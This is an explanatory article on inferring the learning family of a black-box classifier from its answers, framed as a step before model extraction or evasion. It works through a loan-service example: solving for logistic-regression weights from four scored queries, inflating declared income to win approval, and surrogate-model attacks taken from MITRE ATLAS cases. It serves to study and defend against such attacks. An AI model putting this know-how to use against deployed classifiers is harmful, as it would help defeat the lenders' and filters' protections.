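# Inferring the learning family of a black-box classifier before extraction or evasion

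## What is a learning family, and what can be seen of it from outside?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In training, a learning algorithm derives the classifier's rule from past examples whose class is already known. These rules come in several broad kinds, called learning families. Some compare a new input with stored examples, while others add up weighted features and check the total against a cut-off. Family inference is the attempt to work out a classifier's family using only the answers it returns.

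A lender might run an online loan-approval service. An applicant submits three numbers (yearly income, current debt and years of credit history) and gets back a decision. The decision comes from a model, called the target model, that the lender trained on the repayment records of earlier borrowers. The lender shows outsiders neither the records nor the model. Real services work this way, and *Cracking black-box models*, a 2025 paper on family inference by Raül Fabra-Boluda and colleagues, gives credit scoring as its first example of a black box.

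Each possible applicant, described by three numbers, is a point in three-dimensional space, and the model divides that space into regions. *Lecture Notes I* (Meilă, 2023) defines the decision region of a class as the part of the space where the classifier returns that class. Decision boundaries are the surfaces between the regions. With two features, a boundary is a line that can be drawn on paper, which is why most illustrations use two.

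### What a query returns

An outsider has label-only access if the service returns only the class. *Label Forensics* (2025), a study of text classifiers, describes this as access without confidence scores, probabilities or logits (the raw numbers that a neural network converts into probabilities). With score access, the service also returns a number for each class, say 0.63 for "approve" and 0.37 for "refuse". A label in a two-class service carries at most one bit and changes only when a query crosses the boundary, while a score can change with every small change to the input, so it reveals something about the model's shape even far from the boundary.

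*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) notes that model providers increasingly offer only an API endpoint, an address to which a program sends inputs and from which it collects outputs, so outsiders can observe only how the model responds to inputs. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review of attacks on classifiers, describes services that charge for each class decision and estimates that mimicking a classifier may take ten thousand queries or more. The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can afford to send.

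A surrogate model is a model the attacker trains on the target model's outputs. Extraction means copying the target model's parameters or behaviour through queries. Evasion means changing an input so that the target model misclassifies it, as when an applicant who would default changes the debt they declare until the service approves the loan.

### The main families and their rules

Write $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features, $x^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th training example and $y_i$ for its class.

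A **decision tree** is a sequence of threshold checks. Is income at most 30,000? If so, is debt at most 5,000? Each path of checks ends in a leaf $m$, which corresponds to a box $R_m$ in the input space, and the rule is

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_k\, p_{mk}\quad\text{for the leaf } m \text{ with } x\in R_m,$$

where $p_{mk}$ is the share of training examples in that box that belong to class $k$. Each check involves a single feature, so every piece of the boundary runs parallel or perpendicular to the axes, and the whole looks like a staircase. The score is just $p_{mk}$. It stays constant across a box and jumps at the edge, so a tree with eight leaves can return at most eight different scores for "approve". scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library, describes such predictions as piecewise constant and warns that they extrapolate badly.

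*Visualizing statistical models* (Wickham, Cook and Hofmann, 2015) describes a random forest as many simple trees, each fitted to a random subset of the variables and observations. A common version averages the scores of its $T$ trees, $\hat p_k(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t} p^{(t)}_k(x)$. The score still changes in axis-aligned steps, but with a few hundred trees the steps become so fine that the score can look continuous.

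The **k-nearest-neighbour** rule looks up the $K$ old borrowers most similar to the new applicant and lets them vote:

$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac1K\,\#\{\,i\in N_K(x): y_i=k\,\},\qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\max_k \hat p_k(x),$$

with $N_K(x)$ the set of the $K$ closest training examples, usually by straight-line distance. Meilă (2026), in *Lecture Notes I*, points out that this involves no parameters and no training at all; the lender simply keeps every record. For $K=1$ each bit of boundary lies halfway between two old borrowers with different outcomes, and the bits join up into a jagged line (a sawtooth, in the description in *Cracking black-box models*). One odd record can create an island of "approve" in the middle of "refuse" territory. The scores are fractions of $K$. By default scikit-learn uses five neighbours with equal votes, which leaves exactly six possible scores: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and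 1. If the lender instead weights neighbours by closeness, which is another setting in the same library, that giveaway mostly disappears.

**Linear models** weigh the features and add them up. Logistic regression computes

$$P(\text{approve}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

and approves when this exceeds one half, that is, when $w\cdot x+b>0$. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three and a hyperplane beyond that. The score climbs along a smooth S-curve as the applicant moves away from the boundary on the approved side, and its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are exactly $w\cdot x+b$.

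A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the same sign test, but training picks the $w$ and $b$ that give the plane the largest distance to the nearest training points. Its raw score is $w\cdot x+b$, which might be 3.7 or −12 and is not a probability. An operator can convert it to one with Platt scaling, which scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* describes as fitting a logistic regression to the SVM's scores. For a linear SVM, the result is again a logistic curve of a linear function. The boundary and the scores then have the same form as those of logistic regression, so an outsider can hope to learn little more than that the model is linear.

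**Naive Bayes** starts from how each class is distributed. It picks

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_k\; P(k)\prod_{j=1}^{d}P(x_j\mid k),$$

where the product encodes the naive assumption that, within a class, the features are independent of one another. The Gaussian version gives each $P(x_j\mid k)$ a bell curve with its own mean and variance. Taking logarithms shows the shape of the boundary:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid x)}{P(\text{refuse}\mid x)}=c+\sum_j\left(u_jx_j^2+v_jx_j\right).$$

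The equation for Gaussian naive Bayes's boundary contains squares but no products of two different features, so in two dimensions the boundary is typically an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola lined up with the axes. If each feature has the same variance in both classes, the squares cancel and the boundary is straight. *Cracking black-box models* lists naive Bayes with logistic regression as having linear boundaries, which for the Gaussian version is right only in this special case. The scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, because correlated features make the model count the same evidence twice. For this sort of output, scikit-learn's *Naive Bayes* calls the method "a bad estimator", though a decent classifier.

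A **kernel SVM** replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities to certain training examples, the support vectors:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in SV} y_i\alpha_i K(x^{(i)},x)+b,\qquad \hat y(x)=\operatorname{sign} f(x).$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the $\alpha_i$ are weights found in training and $K$ is the kernel. The usual choice is the radial kernel $K(x,x')=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, which is close to 1 for near-identical inputs and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. A larger $\gamma$ makes it fall faster. The boundary is a smooth curve and can close on itself. Wickham and colleagues fitted such a model to three chemical measurements of wines from three grape varieties. In the cube formed by these measurements, the boundary wrapped tightly around one variety and cut out a slice for another, and the remaining space was assigned to the third.

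The raw score is again a signed number. Platt scaling turns it into a probability, but according to scikit-learn's documentation, that probability can disagree with the label. The loan service might therefore approve an applicant and report a 0.47 probability of approval in the same response.

A **neural network** with one hidden layer computes

$$P(\cdot\mid x)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big),$$

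where $W_1,W_2$ are matrices of weights, $b_1,b_2$ are vectors of offsets, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one. If $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, the common "ReLU" choice, the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces joined at angles that need not follow the axes. With an S-shaped $\sigma$ it is a smooth curve. Scores vary continuously in both cases. This is the hardest family to characterise by shape, since a big enough network can come close to any of the boundaries above.

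### Family, form and fitted model

The same model can be described in more or less detail. One description of a lender's model is "the lender uses a decision tree", and a more detailed one is "the lender refuses anyone with an income under 31,400 and a debt over 6,000". Wickham and colleagues separate three levels of detail: the model family, the model form and the fitted model. In their example, the family is "neural network", the form fixes the variables and the number of nodes, and the fitted model has an estimated value for every parameter.

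For classifiers behind a service, the form is best read as the algorithm plus its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Within the tree family, the scikit-learn documentation lists ID3, C4.5, C5.0 and CART as separate algorithms, and each has settings such as the maximum depth. For nearest neighbours, the form is the value of $K$, the distance measure and the voting scheme, and the fitted model is the stored data. Family inference identifies only the top level, the family, so a correct answer still leaves every threshold and weight unknown.

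The top level is also the vaguest. Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, in *Family and Prejudice* (2020), call the usual families folklore, groupings based on how textbooks formulate a method rather than how its models behave. The number of families therefore varies. They cite one scheme with five "tribes" and a comparison that sorted 179 classifiers into 17 families. *Cracking black-box models* uses 11 and represents each by a single algorithm, so "nearest neighbours" there means five neighbours. Several of its 11, including logistic regression and regularised generalised linear models, would count as one family in the list above. An SVM with a linear kernel is grouped by name with radial-kernel SVMs, but it has the same kind of boundary as logistic regression. A classifier's family is therefore definite only once the list of families is fixed, and a finer list makes the family harder to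 infer.

Some papers use "family" differently. *FBI* (2022), which is about recognising known models behind an interface, uses it to mean the set of all variants made from one original model. In that sense, two networks with the same architecture but different training could belong to different families.

### Where the data are dense, and where they run out

Training fits a model to the training examples. Where there are many past borrowers, competent methods tend towards much the same answers because they are fitted to the same records. A model also returns an answer where there are no records, because its rule covers the whole space. No data corrects that answer, so it depends on the form of the rule.

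*Cracking black-box models* illustrates this with a dataset that has two numeric features and four classes. One panel shows the training points, and each of the others shows the class regions that a different technique produced from them. The regions are similar across techniques where training points are dense, but differ greatly where there are few or none, so different techniques can assign the same location to different classes.

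Fabra-Boluda and colleagues note that models also disagree close to the decision boundary, where cases are difficult anyway. A method too rigid for the problem, such as a linear model on data that need a curved boundary, will make errors even where the data are dense.

Sparse regions make up most of the input space once there are more than a few features. Suppose the lender has 50,000 past loans and splits each feature into ten bands. Three features give 1,000 cells. Many of these will hold plenty of loans, but some combinations hardly occur, such as a very high income with a very high debt and no credit history. Ten features give ten billion cells, of which the loans can occupy at most 0.0005%.

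The formulas show what happens out there. Take an ordinary applicant and raise the income without limit, leaving debt and credit history alone:

| Model | Class returned in the end | Score in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or forest | That of the outermost box | Constant after the last income threshold |
| k-nearest-neighbour (equal votes) | Majority among the highest-income borrowers on record | Constant, a multiple of $1/K$ |
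| Logistic regression | Depends on the sign of the income weight | Approaches 0 or 1 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | The class with the wider spread of incomes | Approaches 0 or 1 |
| Radial-kernel SVM | Depends on the sign of $b$ | Raw score approaches $b$ |
| Neural network | Depends on the weights | Usually approaches 0 or 1 with ReLU; levels off with an S-shaped $\sigma$ |

The naive Bayes row implies that if approved borrowers have more varied incomes than refused ones, the model approves applicants with extremely high incomes and also those with extremely low ones, including negative incomes if the service accepts them. The radial SVM assigns the same class to every input far enough from the training data, in any direction.

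This has little effect on ordinary customers, because their applications fall in the dense regions, where a tree and a neural network would mostly give the same decision. For the same reason, a log of ordinary applications is of little use for distinguishing families. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues therefore included artificial inputs from sparse regions when they grouped 65 learning techniques by behaviour. They drew each feature separately, ignoring correlations, which produces combinations that no real applicant would have.

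## Why would an attacker want the family rather than the parameters?

Knowing the learning family helps an attacker decide which attack to run. The family is seldom the goal itself, since attackers usually want a working copy of the target model or an input that the model misclassifies.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Sniffer*, argue most directly that an attacker should identify a model's family, which they call its type, before choosing an attack. They argue that most attacks on paid prediction services work against only one type of model. Because the services hide the type, an attacker who hasn't identified it cannot choose an attack with any confidence. Their program, Sniffer, sends queries to the service and runs one test for each of four types: decision trees, linear models, models with a nonlinear kernel (such as the radial SVM) and neural networks. It then picks a matching attack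 from a stored collection.

Five years earlier, *Identifying the Machine Learning Family from Black-Box Models* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri Ramírez and colleagues, 2018) had given a more cautious reason, that knowing the family may help to identify groups of techniques whose models share vulnerabilities and strengths. This reason concerns the model's weaknesses rather than the attack's compatibility, which is the concern of Ma and colleagues. At the loan service, for example, an attacker who knows the family can judge whether to query again with a higher stated income. Raising it far enough eventually wins approval from a logistic regression with a positive income weight, but gains nothing past a tree's last income threshold.

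### How far attacks depend on the family

Some attacks depend entirely on knowing the family. Suppose the loan service returns exact scores and runs logistic regression. The log-odds of approval are then a linear function of the three features, and the unknowns are the three weights and the offset $b$. Four suitably spread queries give four equations, which the attacker can solve to recover the whole model.

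Now suppose the lender uses a decision tree, and all four invented applicants land in the same leaf, with a score of 0.7. Solving the equations then gives three zero weights, and the "copy" gives everyone 0.7. If the applicants land in different leaves, the solution contains slopes that the tree does not have. The equations have a solution in both cases, so the attacker can discover the mistake only by checking the copy against more of the lender's scores.

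Ma and colleagues give a similar example, a 2020 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that has separate extraction methods for linear SVMs, kernel SVMs and trees. They add that such attacks perform much worse, or fail outright, when the classifier's type is unknown, but they give no figures, and one example is weak support for a claim about most attacks.

Other attacks assume nothing about the family. An attacker can train a surrogate model of any convenient kind and work from that. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes two such cases. In one, researchers found that ProofPoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. They sent many emails through the filter, trained a neural network on the scores and used the network to write malicious emails that got past the real product. The record includes no step in which they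 identify the filter's family. In the other, researchers attacked Kaspersky's malware detector using a surrogate, for which they tried various architectures. Most of their altered files evaded the detector.

So the dependence on family is strong for attacks that solve for a model's parameters and much weaker for attacks that train a surrogate.

### How well services hide the family

Ma and colleagues observed that responses from Amazon SageMaker and Google Cloud do not state the model type. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write that hiding it gives some protection against copying.

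An attacker can also learn about a model without querying it. In one case that MITRE records, researchers learned about Cylance's malware detector from public talks and the company's patent submissions. In another, researchers read published papers to find out which architectures and datasets commercial translation services used.

Error messages can also reveal the family. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined medical risk models that it could only query. Three error lines named the software library behind the model, and one of them reported that the library for a boosting machine had failed to load. The prompt had already described the models, so the auditor gained nothing from this, but an outsider without that description would have learned the family from a single failed request.

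The claim that interfaces hide the family is therefore correct for normal responses but less reliable for the service as a whole. The situation Ma and colleagues describe best fits an operator who publishes nothing and returns generic error messages.

### Whether finding out first saves queries

Even if attacks depend on the family and the service hides it, the attacker could try every attack in turn. Inferring the family first is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less effort than trying them all.

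Take an attacker with four attacks, one for each of Sniffer's types, each costing $n$ queries. Assume that the four types are equally likely and that the attacker can tell whether an attack has worked. Trying the attacks in random order takes 2.5 attempts on average, or $2.5n$ queries. Identifying the type first costs $m$ queries, and the right attack then costs $n$. The extra step pays off if

$$m+n<2.5n,\quad\text{that is, if } m<1.5n,$$

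and this assumes a detector that never errs. If every attack were as cheap as the four-query solution for logistic regression, the detector would have to get by on five queries. For attacks that cost thousands of queries there is far more room.

Reusing queries can make it either less or more worthwhile to identify the family first. An attacker who trains surrogates can use the same stored answers for a tree, a linear model and a network, so trying another family takes more computing time but no more queries. But the queries used to detect the family can also contribute to the attack. Sniffer's test for linear models solves for the weights, so a positive result also gives the attacker a copy of the model.

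In Ma and colleagues' definition, the attacker has a set $C$ of possible types and a budget of $q$ queries, and succeeds by naming the correct type $c\in C$. The definition does not cover the attack that follows, and their paper does not compare attacks with and without knowledge of the type, so it does not measure how much that knowledge saves the attacker.

### What related attacks recover

Several other attacks also query a model and are easy to confuse with family inference, but they differ in what the attacker obtains.

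| Attack | What the attacker learns | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Family inference | Which family on a fixed list the target model belongs to | The right family |
| Hyperparameter inference | Settings within a family, such as the number of layers | The right value for each setting |
| Extraction of parameters | The model's weights or thresholds | Values equal or close to the originals |
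| Extraction of behaviour | A surrogate that gives similar answers | High accuracy or high fidelity |
| Ownership fingerprinting | Whether the target model derives from a particular known model | A correct match |
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | A correct answer for that record |

A copy's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, and its fidelity is the share that match the target model's answers, including the target's mistakes. Suppose a lender's model classifies 900 of 1,000 borrowers correctly, and a copy corrects 30 of its mistakes but otherwise gives the same answers. The copy has 93% accuracy and 97% fidelity. Someone setting up a rival loan service would care about accuracy, while someone looking for applications that the lender will wrongly approve needs fidelity.

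Hyperparameter inference begins once the family is known. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) assumes that the target is a neural network and infers details of its architecture and training, including the optimisation algorithm and the dataset. The method uses a metamodel, a classifier trained on the behaviour of many other models, and it works even when the target returns only a label. In experiments on image classifiers, knowing these details made the targets easier to fool. This is some evidence that knowing more about the target model helps an attack, though the experiments covered only one family.

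According to *FBI*, fingerprinting can recognise only models that the investigator already has on her own machine and can test freely. This applies whether she suspects a particular one (which the paper calls detection) or has no prior idea which it is (identification). A decision tree that a lender trained on its private records has no public original to compare it with. Family inference can still work there, because it needs only examples of trees in general, not a copy of that tree.

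The literature does not separate these attacks clearly. Zhao and colleagues define extraction in their glossary as replicating a model's functionality, but elsewhere they say it may also recover architecture and hyperparameters, which brings it close to family inference. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, lists extraction and membership inference alongside "general attempts to reverse-engineer the model", and family inference fits best under that last heading. The survey also notes that the same techniques interest people with no hostile aim, such as auditors checking whether a supplier's model complies with regulations.

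Family inference also differs in how much information it yields. Naming one of the 11 families in *Cracking black-box models* conveys $\log_2 11\approx 3.5$ bits if all of them are equally likely at the start. If the attacker initially gives one family a 50% chance and the other ten share the rest equally, the average drops to about 2.7 bits.

By comparison, a small neural network for the loan service, with three inputs, 1,000 hidden units and two outputs, has 6,002 parameters, which occupy 192,064 bits at the common precision of 32 bits each. A copy needs fewer bits because many settings give identical decisions (swapping two hidden units does not affect the decisions, for example), but the difference is still enormous.

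If each label gives one bit, an attacker needs at least four labels to tell 11 families apart. In practice it takes more, because most labels hardly depend on the family. With a few hundred queries, an attacker can still reasonably hope to identify the family, but cannot recover thousands of arbitrary parameters from labels alone.

### How the question arose

For years, researchers who attacked classifiers fixed the family from the start. Lowd and Meek's 2005 work on evasion dealt with linear classifiers, and Biggio and colleagues evaluated the security of SVMs in 2014. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from prediction services, using different methods for different model types. None of this work needed family inference, because the attacker in each case already knew the target's family.

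Training one model on another's answers originated outside work on attacks, as a way to turn complicated models into ones that people could understand. Domingos used it for this in 1998, as did Blanco-Vega, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana in 2004. Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana also co-wrote the 2018 paper on family inference, which applies the same technique to a new purpose.

In that paper, Fabra-Boluda and colleagues call identifying the model behind a black box a "novel question". This seems fair for identifying the family, although *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* had addressed a similar question about the inside of neural networks the year before. MITRE added the idea to its catalogue in May 2021. In 2023 Ma and colleagues again presented model type detection as novel, and their nine references do not include the 2018 paper. Research on the question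 therefore uses two terms, "family" and "type", and a search for one can easily miss work that uses the other.

### The entry in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. The July 2026 version of its data file lists family inference as a technique called "Discover AI Model Family" (AML.T0014).

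In its short entry, MITRE says an adversary can learn a model's general family by reading documentation, or by sending "carefully constructed examples" and analysing the responses. Knowing the family, it says, can help the adversary find means of attack and tailor them. Ma and colleagues make the same argument. The entry covers generative and agentic AI as well as predictive models, and cites no research.

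MITRE files the technique under the tactic Discovery, in which an adversary tries to "figure out your AI environment". Another tactic, Reconnaissance, covers gathering information to plan future operations, which in everyday language includes family inference. ATLAS lists Reconnaissance first, gaining access to the model fourth and Discovery tenth. That order suits inference by queries, which requires access, better than reading documentation, which anyone can do beforehand. Extraction and membership inference come under a different tactic, Exfiltration, because the attacker takes something of value.

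Three mitigations are attached to the entry:

- **Make outputs less informative.** The suggestions are to show fewer results, use less specific classes, apply randomised smoothing or reduce the precision of scores. MITRE repeats the same list word for word for four other techniques, including extraction, so it is not specific to hiding the family.
- **Limit the number of queries.**
- **Use several different models**, to mislead adversaries about which type is in use.

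Oddly, MITRE links the ATLAS mitigation for limiting the public release of technical information to more than a dozen techniques but not to this one, even though documentation is the first route the entry mentions. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, reproduces the entry on its page *Discover AI Model Family*, but the page suggests no defences because it doesn't yet define any artifacts (the files, messages and other objects that an attack touches).

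ATLAS also rates each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. MITRE's *secure ai v2 release* (2026) announced a filter for these ratings, meant to help users separate emerging threats from mature ones.

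MITRE rates "Discover AI Model Family" as Feasible, its lowest level. A related technique, discovering which classes a model can output, is rated Demonstrated, and in one case study a red team used it to list the people a face identification service could recognise. Family inference does not appear in any of the 41 case studies numbered 0 to 38, 66 and 67. It probably does not appear in the others either, since by MITRE's definitions a recorded incident would make the technique Realized.

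The rating may be a little low. Ma and colleagues built Sniffer to run against five commercial platforms, including Google Cloud and Amazon SageMaker. That looks like a demonstration on a realistic system, although their paper gives no results for any of the five.

The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that attackers do not infer the family. The queries cause no damage, and an operator who noticed them could take them for ordinary use or testing. Incident reports tend to begin with the harm. An attacker who learned the family by reading about the model would not be recorded under this technique either. When researchers set out to replicate the language model GPT-2, for instance, they took its architecture and training settings from public documentation, and MITRE recorded that step under Reconnaissance, as a search of open technical databases.

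## Can different families be told apart from their answers at all?

An outsider can infer a property of a hidden model only if models that differ in that property also give different answers. Statisticians call such a property identifiable. Strictly speaking, learning families are not identifiable, because different families can produce some of the same rules. If two families can both produce the lender's rule, either could have produced every answer the service will ever give, so more queries can't tell them apart.

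### Where the families overlap

A tree that only checks whether income is above 30,000 approves exactly the same applicants as a linear rule with weight 1 on income, weight 0 on the other two features and an offset of −30,000. Labels alone cannot distinguish the two, but scores would, because this tree produces only two different scores while the linear rule's score varies with income.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression can coincide even in their scores. Mitchell (2020), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, a draft textbook chapter, derives the log-odds of approval for Gaussian naive Bayes when each feature has the same standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in both classes:

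$$b+\sum_j w_jx_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\mu_{j,\text{approve}}-\mu_{j,\text{refuse}}}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the class means. This is the formula for logistic regression. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, keep the variances equal across classes for the same reason when they compare the two methods on problems with many classes. There are also hybrids: *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) sets out to bridge the two methods, so the border between them is not even a clean line.

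Software usually estimates a separate variance for each class, and two estimates are hardly ever exactly equal. They can be close enough to cause the same trouble. Take a naive Bayes model that uses only income, in thousands, and was trained on equal numbers of approved and refused borrowers. Approved borrowers have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 21, refused ones a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. The log-odds of approval come to about

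$$0.000116\,x^2+0.0384\,x-1.76.$$

This model approves anyone with an income above roughly 41,000. Because of the squared term, it also approves anyone who declares an income below about −371,000. If the service does not process negative incomes, an outsider who sees only labels will find only one threshold, as with a linear model.

### What a finite number of answers can rule out

Some families are so flexible that they overlap with all the others, and no finite set of labels can rule them out. For any list of distinct queries and their labels, a tree can reproduce every label by giving each query its own leaf. A nearest-neighbour model with $K=1$ can do the same by storing the list, and so can a large enough neural network.

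A few answers can rule out a linear model, because its answer changes at most once along any straight line through the input space. If three applicants differ only in income and the service refuses the poorest, approves the middle one and refuses the richest, the model is not linear.

Queries that don't line up this way are less informative. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* that a linear rule can produce every possible labelling of $n+1$ points in general position, where $n$ is the number of features. (In three dimensions, general position means that no three points share a line and no four share a plane.) The loan model's answers for four such applicants therefore can't show an outsider whether it is linear.

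Labels can rule out a linear classifier but cannot confirm one, because a large enough tree also fits any answers that a linear rule gives. They can neither rule out nor confirm a tree.

Property testing answers a weaker version of the question. With probability at least 3/4, a tester for linear rules must accept a linear function and reject one that differs from every linear rule on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, say 5%. For functions that are close to linear but not linear, either verdict is acceptable. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the efficient testers work when inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in every direction. They multiply each input by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and average the results. Among all rules with the same approval rate, linear ones maximize the length of this average.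 If half of all inputs are approved, a linear rule gives a squared length of $2/\pi\approx0.64$, whereas a rule that approves when two features have the same sign gives zero.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on what the tester knows about the inputs. The tree result in the last row comes from a list of known bounds in *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2025).

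| Question | Inputs | Queries or examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it linear? | Known Gaussian distribution, tester chooses queries | A constant number, whatever $n$ is |
| Is it linear? | Expected to be Gaussian; tester may decline to answer if they are not | At most of the order of $n^{2/3}$ |
| Is it linear? | Unknown distribution, tester chooses queries | Roughly $n$, about as many as learning the rule |
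| Is it linear? | Unknown distribution, random labelled examples only | Proportional to $n/\varepsilon$, the same as learning |
| Is it a tree of size $s$? | Yes/no features, all combinations equally likely | At most about $s/\varepsilon$ |

These are growth rates, so they don't predict the actual number of queries for a service with three features. The tree test also needs its size limit, because without one every rule on yes/no features can be written as a tree.

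An attacker can invent applicants from a Gaussian distribution and use the test in the first row, which needs few queries. The result then applies to the invented applicants, and the model may look quite different on the lender's real customers. Rare classes cause another problem. A fraud detector that flags one transaction in 10,000 differs from "never flag anything", which is a linear rule, on only 0.01% of inputs, so an ordinary test will accept it as close to linear. Chen, De and colleagues instead measure the difference relative to the number of flagged inputs. They prove that, by this measure, the number of queries needed to test for linear rules grows at least roughly as fast as $\log n$, whereas the ordinary test needs only a constant number.

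### From proof to likelihood

Since queries cannot prove a family, the attacker has to settle for a probability. Bayes' rule gives it:

$$P(\text{family}\mid\text{answers})\propto P(\text{family})\,P(\text{answers}\mid\text{family}).$$

The last factor depends on what a method usually produces when trained on real data, which is a much narrower range than it could produce in principle. Suppose an attacker places 20 queries just either side of a sloping line, and all 20 answers fit a linear rule. A tree could have given those answers, but a tree trained on loan records approximates a slope with steps, and some of the steps would probably put a query on the wrong side. If trained trees fit the line this well once in 200 cases and logistic regressions always do, even odds become 200 to 1 in favor of logistic regression. The answers don't change the odds between logistic regression and equal-variance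 naive Bayes, because both produce linear rules.

Either logistic regression or naive Bayes might have produced the service's weights. An attacker who also had the lender's training records might be able to tell which, by fitting both models and seeing which set of weights matches. Mitchell notes that the two methods can give different results even though they share a formula. Logistic regression picks the weights that best predict the classes, while naive Bayes computes them from class means and variances and ignores correlations between features. Zheng and colleagues show, under some assumptions about the data, that the number of training examples needed to approach the best achievable error grows as $\log n$ for naive Bayes and as $n$ for logistic regression.

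The one-in-200 figure was invented for the example. To get real figures, someone has to train many kinds of model on many datasets and compare their answers using a measure of agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure is the share of inputs on which two models return the same class. It is misleading when one class dominates, because two models that both refuse nearly everyone will agree most of the time whatever their families. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

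$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each model assigned classes at random, at its own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare models, describes it as probably the most prominent measure that corrects for chance.

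Suppose two loan models classify the same 1,000 applicants:

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A refuses | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 applicants, so $p_o=0.9$. Each approves 10%, so chance alone gives $p_e=0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$, and

$$\kappa=\frac{0.9-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.44.$$

If each model had approved half the applicants and they had still agreed on 900, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.8.

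Kappa is either 0 or undefined when one of the two models gives every input the same class. If model A refuses every applicant and model B approves 1%, they agree on 99% of applicants, but kappa is 0. If both refuse everyone, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Either can happen with queries far from the training data, where some models return a single class over huge areas.

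The choice of inputs matters as much as the formula. Two models that are each 95% accurate on a test set can disagree on at most 10% of it, whatever their families.

### The behavioural taxonomy of 2020

Fabra-Boluda and colleagues used kappa to find out which techniques behave alike. In *Family and Prejudice*, they took 100 public datasets from OpenML, an online repository, and cleaned them, for instance by removing features with many missing values. They dropped any dataset that lost more than 30% of its features or examples, which left 75 datasets, 42 with two classes and 33 with more. They trained 65 classifiers on each, many of which are the same algorithm with different settings, such as nearest neighbours with $K=3$ and $K=5$.

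For each dataset they then generated artificial test inputs. They drew each numeric feature from a normal distribution fitted to its training values, without limits, so some inputs fell outside the range of the training data. They drew categorical features in proportion to how often each value occurred. All 65 models classified these inputs, and the researchers computed kappa for each of the 2,080 pairs.

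The researchers measured the distance between every two techniques by averaging $1-\kappa$ over the datasets. They then used hierarchical clustering to merge the closest techniques into groups and the closest groups into larger ones. The distance between two groups was the distance between their least similar members. They chose the number of groups using the silhouette score, which compares how close each technique is to its own group and to the nearest other group. The average score was highest at 18 groups, but it never reached 0.5 for any number they tried, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation, so the boundaries between groups are fairly soft.

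Some textbook families survived better than others:

| Textbook family | Where its members ended up, using all 75 datasets |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | One group, with a method based on selected prototypes |
| Naive Bayes | One group, with shrinkage discriminant analysis |
| Neural networks | Multilayer networks together; radial basis function networks in a separate group |
| Support vector machines | Linear ones with logistic regression; polynomial and radial ones in their own group |
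| Decision trees | C5.0 and J48 together; conditional inference trees alone; CART with bagging |
| Random forests | Standard versions together; conditional inference forests with boosting |
| Discriminant analysis | Spread over five groups |

The linear SVMs are the clearest case of a misleading name, and the clustering placed them according to their linear boundary. Shrinkage discriminant analysis probably joined naive Bayes for a similar reason. At the setting the researchers used, it treats features as uncorrelated, as naive Bayes does.

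The groups also depended on the data. With only the two-class datasets, the linear group stayed together, but shrinkage discriminant analysis separated from naive Bayes, and SVMs with quadratic and cubic kernels grouped with the neural networks. With only the multiclass datasets, linear SVMs grouped with radial SVMs instead of logistic regression, and quadratic and cubic SVMs grouped with nearest neighbours. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues suggest that this comes from the way two-class methods are extended to more classes. An SVM separates two classes, so a problem with ten classes needs many SVMs and a way to combine their outputs, whereas multinomial logistic regression fits all ten classes at once. The researchers also suspect that their artificial inputs contributed, because many lie where there was no training data and where SVMs with different kernels may extrapolate alike.

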